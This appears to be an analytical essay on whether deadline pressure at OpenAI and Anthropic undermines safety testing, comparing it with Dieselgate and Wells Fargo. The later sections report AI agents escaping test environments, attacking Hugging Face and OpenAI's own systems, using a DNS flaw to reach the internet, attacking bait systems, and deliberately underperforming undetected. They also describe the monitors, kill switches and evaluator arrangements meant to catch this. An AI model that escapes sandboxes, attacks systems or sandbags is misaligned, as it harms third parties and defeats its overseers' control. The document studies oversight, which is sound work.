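Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, but they were anonymous, and some may have worked outside the companies. They were also predicting what executives would do with unreleased models. If the companies hold those models back, either the fear was wrong or the warnings helped.

### Who is left to object?

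Resigning draws attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next one. Suppose six people on a ten-person testing team would oppose a rushed launch. If three of them resign and the company replaces them with people who accept its pace, only three of the ten will still object, even though no one who stayed has changed their mind.

Staff who can easily find another job are more likely to quit when pressed to cut corners, because leaving is easier than a long argument. Quitting protects them from the pressure but can leave their team less able to resist it. The effect depends on who replaces them. After a well-known resignation, a company might hire more cautious people to repair its reputation, or cautious people might stop applying. Those who stay can also gain influence if executives fear more resignations.

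### Freedom to speak without power over a launch

A third condition in both scandals was that people stood to suffer personally for admitting that the target could not be met honestly. Staff at AI companies can now at least say, without an obvious penalty, that AI in general is dangerous and companies are moving too fast. Anthropic's alignment lead publicly sided with Coxon, and more than two months later, in late November, Mills still referred to him by that title. It helps that chief executives say similar things, whereas Wells Fargo's leaders never told the public that selling eight products to a household might be a mistake.

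Telling a manager that a particular model should miss its launch date, however, immediately threatens colleagues' plans, and anyone who takes that objection outside the company usually has to reveal confidential information. The people who described GPT-4o's compressed review stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, and OpenAI dismissed the three researchers over information that had left the company. The third condition may therefore still hold for specific findings, at least at OpenAI. None of these accounts describes Anthropic punishing someone who objected to a launch, though cases that both sides kept private would not appear in them.

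Even employees who can speak safely may not be able to change a launch date. OpenAI went ahead despite staff objections over GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the monitoring of its newest models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks after Coxon resigned, although his warning was about the direction of the industry rather than that model. Employees at Volkswagen also spoke up, and the work continued.

Staff have had more success in changing what companies say and the terms they offer. OpenAI gave way over Kokotajlo's shares. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to two people at the meeting. But two people with knowledge of the matter told the *New York Times* that the companies feared an agreement to pause would break antitrust law. Astral Codex Ten argues that organised employees could get around this,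 because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies.

### What protection does the law give?

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. The signatories of the 2024 letter pointed out that this did not help them, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. A tester who reports that a large developer skipped a test promised in its safety framework is now reporting a possible violation.

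SB 53 also includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The phrase "specific danger" could exclude the most common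 complaint in AI. A tester who says that four days were too few to find out whether a model is dangerous has not identified a danger, even if the lack of time explains why none was found.

On Astral Codex Ten's reading, American labour law may help such a tester more. It protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, which the post argues can include safety team staffing and audit requirements. Two testers who jointly ask for another week might therefore have some protection that a tester asking alone would not. If employees strike over a safety issue that does not affect their own work, however, the company could lawfully dismiss them.

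These laws would make it less risky for people to report bad news, but wouldn't give them a say in the launch. They also work slowly. A dismissed tester might win a retaliation case a year later, long after the model came out on schedule.

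## Does belief in a mission restrain corner-cutting or excuse it?

Legal protection helps only testers who want to object. Some people join AI companies because they think AI is dangerous and want to help make it safe. That belief could discourage them from cutting corners before a launch, or it could help them justify doing so.

Belief in a mission could restrain employees from cutting corners. A Volkswagen engineer who went along with the defeat device still got what he had presumably taken the job for, a salary and a car that sold, whereas a safety tester at an AI company who lets a dangerous model out has failed at the work she joined to do. If she thinks AI could kill people on a huge scale, she is also at risk herself, and a bonus would hardly make up for that. She can also quote the company's own safety statements to managers who want to hurry.

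Belief in a mission could also give employees an excuse to cut corners. Suppose a tester believes that someone will soon build very powerful AI whatever her company does, that the world will be safer if a careful company gets there first, and that her company is the careful one. She might decide that shortening a check is less harmful than a delay that could let someone worse take the lead.

In an invented example, the tester guesses that a month's delay raises the chance of a careless rival taking the lead by one percentage point, and that such a leader would add ten points to the chance of a catastrophe. The delay then adds 0.1 points of risk. She also guesses that the remaining tests have a 5% chance of finding a flaw, and that launching with the flaw would add one point to the chance of a catastrophe. Skipping the tests adds only 0.05 points, so she can sincerely conclude that it is safer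 to skip them.

Small changes in the numbers reverse the answer. If the flaw would add three points instead of one, skipping the tests adds 0.15 points and she should wait. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has reason to choose the higher figure, so believing that the stakes are enormous does not by itself favour the launch. The excuse also requires her to believe that her company's lead matters more than this test. Nobody can measure the four numbers, so she would be guessing them while her colleagues waited to launch.

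### Do the companies claim that they must lead?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also warns against a race that leaves no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead.

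*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), a critical blog post, divides Anthropic's founding idea into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies are at the frontier, so they have to stay there. The second is that competition on safety will push rivals to improve theirs. Amodei made a version of the first claim in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He added that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit".

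None of these statements explicitly permits staff to shorten a safety check to stay ahead. An employee would have to conclude alone that this is acceptable, and could use the same documents to argue for waiting. Anthropic has come closest to drawing that conclusion in public, when it dropped its promise to pause and its chief science officer defended the decision by pointing to the competition.

### Volkswagen and Wells Fargo had missions too

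For years Wells Fargo told its staff that the bank's vision was to satisfy customers' financial needs and help them succeed. A banker who believed this could see cross-selling as a service, since a customer with more products would have more needs met. Volkswagen's plan through 2018 was to become the economic and environmental leader among carmakers. The plan came after the 2006 decision to use the defeat device, so it cannot explain that decision, but it was in place while staff refined the software. The head of the engine department had promoted "green diesel" within weeks of letting work on the device go ahead.

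John Bingham, a management researcher, told BYU News that Enron was "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization". Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

A worthy stated purpose therefore offers little protection against corner-cutting. But these purposes came from management, and there is no sign that many bank tellers chose their jobs out of concern about the harm banks might do. Some AI safety researchers did choose their field because of its dangers, before any employer gave them a mission statement. The argument that belief in a mission restrains corner-cutting is stronger for them than for employees who adopted the company's purpose after joining.

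### Misconduct for the company's sake

Psychologists call misconduct meant to help one's employer "unethical pro-organisational behaviour". In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) expected more of it from employees who identify strongly with their organisation, which roughly means taking its successes and failures personally. Two field studies supported the narrower conclusion that employees who identified strongly were more likely to behave this way if they also believed firmly in reciprocity, the idea that one should repay good treatment.

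According to KSL's *Professor*, Bingham described the finding more broadly, saying that very conscientious employees justify unethical acts "because they believe in their company". That is close to the excuse argument, but the study's result concerned identification and reciprocity, and a conscientious person may have little of either.

Most later studies use the six-statement questionnaire from the 2010 paper, which Gigol (2021) reprints in *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior*. People rate each statement from 1 (absolutely disagree) to 7 (absolutely agree). The statements are about whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good, withhold bad news about its products from customers, or conceal damaging information from the public. Gigol's 389 respondents, all employees in Poland,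 averaged 3.0.

None of the six statements describes doing a check badly, so this research is better evidence on whether committed staff would leave a bad result out of a system card than on whether they would stop testing on day five.

Employees who identify more strongly with their employer tend to be slightly more willing to misbehave for it. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.188 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.251), after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average identification would also be above average in willingness to misbehave for their employer, compared with 44% of the rest. That difference is too small to predict what a particular tester will do. The link was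 about as strong for newcomers as for long-serving employees.

Identifying with a company is also different from believing in its mission. Gigol measured identification with a single statement, "I identify with my company". A safety researcher might give that statement a low score and still care intensely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares to warn about those dangers, showed that someone can care about them without identifying with the company.

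Two studies link moral or ethical leadership to both more and less misconduct on a company's behalf. *Moral Leadership and Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior* (Wang and Li, 2019) surveyed 161 MBA students and 205 employees in China, each in two rounds. People who saw their leaders as moral identified more with their supervisors, which was linked to more misconduct. They were also more inclined to take responsibility, which was linked to less misconduct. *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 20,957 people and found that ethical leadership generally has both effects. A good relationship with the leader was linked to more misconduct, but ethical leadership also made people less likely to set aside their moral standards, which reduced misconduct.

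This suggests that an admired chief executive who talks about safety could make an AI company's staff either more or less careful. They may take more personal responsibility for what they release, or they may trust that someone so concerned about safety would never approve a dangerous launch.

Employees whose misconduct helps their company may be acting out of self-interest rather than for the company. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Steele, Rees and Berry, 2024), the average correlation between this kind of misconduct and traits and attitudes that reflect concern for the organisation was 0.09. For those that reflect concern for oneself, it was 0.33. The data supported seven of the eight predictions based on self-interest, but only two of the eight based on a wish to help the employer.

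At an AI company, belief in the mission is hard to separate from financial interest, because employees who own shares can tell themselves that "the world needs us to be first" when they are also protecting their savings. This suggests that an investigator should look at who gains from a shortened check before accepting that someone shortened it for humanity's sake, though it does not show that people who talk about the mission are insincere.

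The largest review, *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour*, covers 410 studies and 140,808 people. It found that employees are more likely to act unethically on their organisation's behalf both when influences attract them to it and when influences put them under stress. Identification with the organisation explained part of the effect of attraction. A company with an inspiring mission and tight launch dates could therefore have both kinds of influence at once.

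### What people admit on a form

Nearly all of this evidence comes from employees describing themselves. *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior*, a study of staff at one company, lists the usual problems with self-reports. People may give answers that make them look good. When the same person reports both the motive and the misconduct, a habit of agreeing with statements can by itself produce a correlation between the two. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who has already lied for an employer may come to feel more attached to it.

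Another difficulty is that the questionnaire's "I would" statements ask people to predict their own behavior. Some researchers ask about past behavior instead. *Standing in customers' shoes* used statements such as "I exaggerated the truth about my company's products", and also measured how much people tried to make a good impression so that it could adjust for this. The adjustment helps correct for vanity, but it helps less when people are afraid to answer truthfully. An employee who has hidden a dangerous result has strong reasons not to admit it, and one who admits that she would lie may be more honest than a colleague who denies it.

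### Can good deeds license bad ones?

Belief in a mission could also excuse corner-cutting through moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad. A tester who has spent a year making models safer might feel that she has earned one shortcut. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who first had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job.

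A meta-analysis of 91 studies with 7,397 participants (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) found that moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, had a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Several large replications then found a much smaller effect or none. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the literature to adjust for journals' preference for positive results. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which is effectively zero. Moral licensing may well happen, but the evidence is too uncertain to support much of the case against mission-driven companies.

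*Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies and found that people who report more misconduct on their employer's behalf also report more voluntary helpfulness at work (a correlation of 0.23) and more breaking of the organisation's own rules (also 0.23). Licensing would predict roughly this pattern, because people who feel they have done a lot for the company may feel entitled to break some of its rules. But the same correlations would also appear if some people do more of everything outside their job description.

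### The "race to the top"

Anthropic answers the charge that its mission excuses haste by saying that its example makes other companies more careful. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, and he insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

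His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and does not say which practices spread this way. Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

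This mechanism rewards practices that candidates can see from outside, so competition for recruits might produce longer system cards without making testing less hurried. Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as Lockwood quotes it, presents system cards as a sacrifice because they take effort "we could have spent on pursuing maximal commercial advantage". On his own theory, they are not purely a sacrifice, because they also help Anthropic hire.

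Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in that being ahead helps a company run the race to the top but also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, which pushes rivals to do both. He thinks this might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were good enough, but he considers even its "top" woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can run the race to the top from second place, though with less force.

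That concession weakens the excuse for shortening a check more than it weakens Anthropic's overall strategy. A tester has good reason to fear that three more weeks of testing will ruin the mission if a company loses its influence as soon as a rival is ahead, but little reason if a company in second place keeps most of it. Amodei says only that the race doesn't work "quite as powerfully" from behind, which sounds closer to keeping most of it.

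The race to the top also gives staff a reason not to cut corners in secret. Rivals cannot copy a careful test that nobody ran, and if the public learned that Anthropic had faked one, the example would do harm. The argument is weaker against corners that the company cuts openly and calls acceptable, because rivals may copy those too.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission, and in the same essay he announced that it had delayed training its next model. Thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He is more sceptical of Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice in time and then stop. A believer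 in the mission faces a smaller version of this problem before each launch, because they have to notice anything wrong while hoping that nothing is.

### What would count as evidence?

Existing cases give some support to both arguments. Staff at several companies have objected publicly or resigned, as the restraint argument predicts, but outsiders rarely hear from people who talked themselves out of objecting. In the clearest reported refusal to slow down, OpenAI executives cited the release schedule to two employees who were worried about monitoring. The case would fit the excuse argument better if the executives had appealed to the good of the world, though executives who believed they were serving it might not have bothered to say so.

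A company could learn more by surveying its staff several months before a launch, asking separately about loyalty to the company, concern about AI's dangers and belief that the company must stay ahead. It could then count the specific objections each group raised as the date approached. If belief in the mission restrains corner-cutting, the people most worried about AI should raise more objections than colleagues who saw the same results. If it excuses corner-cutting, those who think the company must lead should raise fewer, especially just after a rival's release. Silence would be hard to interpret, because people also stop objecting when someone fixes the problem or when they become afraid.

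An experiment could deal with part of that difficulty. Researchers could show employees of several companies the same invented, borderline test result and ask whether they would launch. A random half would also be told that a less careful rival plans to release a similar model next week. If this news increased willingness to launch more among employees who believe most strongly that their company should lead than among the others, that would support the excuse argument. The answers would still be predictions about an imaginary launch, like the answers to the 2010 questionnaire.

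No such measurement has featured in the public disputes over launches, though a company could hold one privately. A company might also grant the access it requires. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR concluded that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly doubled in a year.

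## What do the pauses and postponed releases of 2026 show?

Volkswagen cheated on the emissions test rather than hold back its car. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training a model or held back a release, and gave safety as the reason. If launch dates put as much pressure on AI companies as the sales goal put on Volkswagen, such delays should be rare, because someone would have weakened the safety check before it could delay a launch.

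A delay does not prove that a company is honest, since Volkswagen's first cars with the new engine were also late. It matters more whether a company keeps a check unchanged after an unwelcome result, and whether that result changes a release. Several of the 2026 delays affected only training, so they are weaker evidence of whether a tester can stop a launch.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

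OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents that the company was running through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and built themselves a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
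|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters | From July, then restored piece by piece | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Time to secure training and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence of good behaviour and better security |
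| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September | A model got past network isolation |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | Safety measures had to keep pace |

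OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, starting before it issued any warning about Astra, the model whose delay made headlines in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. OpenAI said the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had taken no part in the attack. The company held the largest run for longer, while smaller runs supplied evidence about how the models behaved.

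Staff also had a written reason to restrict work on Astra once they suspected it was Critical, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, even if the company has no plans to release them.

OpenAI wrote in its August post on the Hugging Face incident that it had concentrated its monitoring on models its own staff used and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. On 1 September it added that the safeguards on its public products at the time would, in its view, have prevented the attack. So it seems to have had a working protection that it had not applied to this kind of test. Neither post mentions a deadline. The evidence for schedule pressure comes from the two employees who had asked for better monitoring months earlier and heard from executives that the tests had to go ahead quickly. California has since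 sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges an internal culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counts the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has yet ruled on these claims.

Accounts of the September pause differ slightly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, connects it to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises a more exact account that OpenAI gave on 18 November. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its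 most capable models for 11 days. This is probably the same event as the chatbot incident.

The date is awkward for OpenAI because the company had restarted its largest run only 23 days earlier, after putting new security requirements in place. The model that escaped may have been in a different run, and no company can find every flaw in advance. Still, OpenAI had decided for itself when its research systems were safe enough to resume work, and at least one of those systems was not safe enough.

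### The release that researchers stopped

The postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that bad news can stop a launch. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that OpenAI held the model back because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

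Customers want an agent that works alone for hours to be persistent, but persistence is less useful when the agent is trying to get around a security rule than when it is trying to get around a bug. OpenAI therefore gave up, at least for a while, an improvement it could have sold, whereas a company in Volkswagen's position would have shipped the model and described the persistence as a feature.

The circumstances make the case less clear. OpenAI announced the postponement eight days after the September incident and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. The *Wall Street Journal* had already broken the story. Researchers probably found it easier to get executives to listen that week than in a quiet month, and executives had more to lose by ignoring them.

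On 17 November, 50 days after the postponement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, according to Exame (2026). That might have been enough time for OpenAI to correct the fault, or for managers to become more willing to accept it.

### Anthropic's delays

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. This delay began five months before the Hugging Face incident, so not every delay was a reaction to it.

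Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke out of tests, and the British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests of hacking ability. Axios reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic tightened its rules and temporarily suspended some evaluations in which models had internet access, according to Exame. Suspending a test prevents the model from attacking anyone during it, but staff also learn less about the model. If managers keep the launch date while an evaluation is suspended, the testers lose time, as they would in a rushed launch.

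In the postponement announced on 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, for one model. The delay is "at least six weeks", so it could last longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei explains the postponement. It is narrower than some headlines implied, and Amodei did not say that training had stopped across the company.

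Reports also differ on how far Anthropic limited its releases. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models but was still updating its Mythos and Fable lines. Tech Trenches described a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the programs that detect misuse. The Tech Trenches description fits better with the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although the hold could have started after that.

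Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay to pre-training. This may well be true of the decision itself, but Anthropic made that decision after a summer in which models at several companies escaped from tests, and those escapes must have affected what its staff considered adequate security.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was using the delay to move more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The transfers matter because staff can keep making the next model more capable while a training run is postponed, but not if they have moved to security work for the winter.

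### What did the delays cost?

Both companies called their delays expensive, but neither said how much money they cost. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. On 30 November it said that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

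Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would lose it about half of its lead. It would lose less if the rival also slowed down, or if the staff Anthropic moved to security prevented accidents that would have slowed later training.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news came out, which leads the Tech Trenches blogger to doubt that the delay cost much. But the blogger concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which could explain much of the rise. More importantly, the blogger also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, so attentive investors had known for five weeks.

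The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account of the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. For that reason, the blogger at Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, but still complains that outsiders have only the company's word for the delay, since they never saw the original November date and will not see the day when training starts. The prospectus lists the delay as a business risk, in a section where the company had little reason to boast about its caution.

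### Evidence before training continues

OpenAI changed its procedures as well as its schedule. On the day it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries in which failures kill people. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected complexity with each gain in ability.

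The important change is in the burden of proof. When a team must show that a model is safe enough before work continues, running out of time stops the work instead of letting it go ahead. According to IT之家, OpenAI was telling the public by November that its safety cases would slow releases.

A safety case can still become a formality. The people who write it usually want training to continue, know which reviewers are strict, and can present four days of testing as sufficient. Ford's managers signed off on checks nobody had performed. A safety case also cannot stop a launch if the executive who wants the launch decides whether the case is good enough. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour by models, but its leaders have had the power to overrule their safety advisers since at least 2025.

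OpenAI also divides its safeguards by stage, as the outline of its *Managing frontier AI risk* shows. During research, it confines models to isolated computers. OpenAI says that Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation, which can block their use, before employees can use them internally. It adds further protections against misuse at public release. An early review has the advantage of happening before anyone has promised customers a date. However, managers can treat approval at one stage as a reason to hurry the next.

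Some of the new rules leave less to managers' discretion. An automated system monitors what models do and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A tool called Control Room can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the research team hasn't built its own off switch. On paper, then, staff no longer need to be sure an alarm is real before they stop work. Frequent false alarms would make this rule harder to follow, because a team that has repeatedly lost time to them will be tempted to declare the next one false too.

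OpenAI also used the delay to write a new test. Staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added bait: surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards on public products, tried to attack these systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Developing such a test was a good use of the extra weeks. Astra's result is only partly reassuring, because a model that recognises bait will also leave it alone, and OpenAI later found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

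Under its main new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set the period at 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which projects qualify. The rule gives staff a fixed two weeks that a rival's announcement should not shorten, but it doesn't restrict when a model is released.

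### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. thezvi, who describes the terms in detail, considers all four organisations good choices.

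He also concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they may talk to. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and got a narrower task. Transluce may not publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he heard auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

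The dismissed researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check most of their complaint by comparing the terms with the pledge. OpenAI answers that it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government. As thezvi points out, a company can satisfy the Accord and still fall short of what its chief executive promised.

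None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. For the question of pressure, this gap in their assignments matters more than the missing Slack account, because that check is how an evaluator would discover that a team had dropped a test to meet a launch date. Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester told Apollo that she had asked for another week and been refused, Apollo might never be able to publish her account, although it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI cannot, however, demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

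A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should come closer, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions. The first agreements came too late to influence GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the day after signing them.

### Does bad news now stop launches?

On a favourable reading, the events of 2026 show that the comparison with Volkswagen no longer holds. Researchers reported problems, executives listened, and the companies accepted delays that helped their rivals. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model, and the company's head of safety systems explained the reason in public. At Volkswagen, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document in which they had explained their software.

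A sceptic would reply that the companies mostly acted after something had gone wrong that they could not hide. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, could have disclosed it even if OpenAI had not. The companies also decide when a delay ends. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so its policy did not require it to wait until January. And the companies kept releasing products. OpenAI's *Safety*, a dated list of its announcements, includes GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

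The new releases are the weakest part of the sceptical case. A good check should let some models through and stop others, and a company that released nothing for six months would not have shown that its tests could distinguish between the two. The sceptics' point about timing is stronger, because Volkswagen also changed course when regulators threatened its 2016 models, and nobody takes its confession in September 2015 as evidence that employees had been freely reporting bad news to senior managers.

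OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the evidence of its own staff, which supports the favourable reading and is not what the comparison with Dieselgate would have predicted. Nobody outside the company could have measured the model's behaviour before its release, and OpenAI could have launched it and called any trouble a surprise. The decision is enough to reject the idea that launch dates always take priority at AI companies, but not to show that safety concerns usually override them. In late November, employees at both companies still feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

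The delays also provide little evidence about testers' most common complaint, that they have too little time. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because of an attack, a fault in a model or weak security. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run comes closest to what a hurried tester would ask for, because the company was waiting for more evidence rather than reacting to a bad result. But that run was training future versions of Astra, and no launch depended on it that month. No public account from 2026 describes a tester who said a test was unfinished and was given two more weeks before a launch.

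### Records that could settle the question

If GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than GPT-6.1 on the same tests for unauthorised behaviour, with the same pass mark, then OpenAI used the seven weeks to fix a problem. If the scores were similar, OpenAI probably changed its standard for release. An evaluator would need to run the tests again, because a newer model might be better at recognising when it is being tested.

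A count of refused requests to delay a launch would be even more useful, because companies announce the delays they grant but have no reason to announce their refusals. A company that granted five of six requests from staff in a year would be listening to its testers, but if it granted five of 60, the public would see the same five delays. An evaluator inside the company could keep this count, provided employees could report a refusal without going through the manager who had refused.

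It would also help if companies wrote down, at the start of a pause, the conditions for resuming work. Outsiders could then check whether a company had met those conditions or had dropped one when a rival released a new model. OpenAI said on 30 November that it has to make these decisions without knowing whether other developers apply similar standards, and that uncertainty makes it tempting to drop conditions. If a company ended a pause on the day of a competitor's launch with half the conditions unmet, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

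Evaluators could also test the review of safety cases. With the agreement of a few senior people, they could submit a seriously flawed safety case for an invented training run and see whether the reviewers sent it back. The flaw might be a missing evaluation or a result from the wrong version of the model. They could do this once in an ordinary week and once in the week before a major launch. If reviewers caught the flaw in the ordinary week but missed it before the launch, the company would learn how its deadlines affect its checks without putting a real model at risk.
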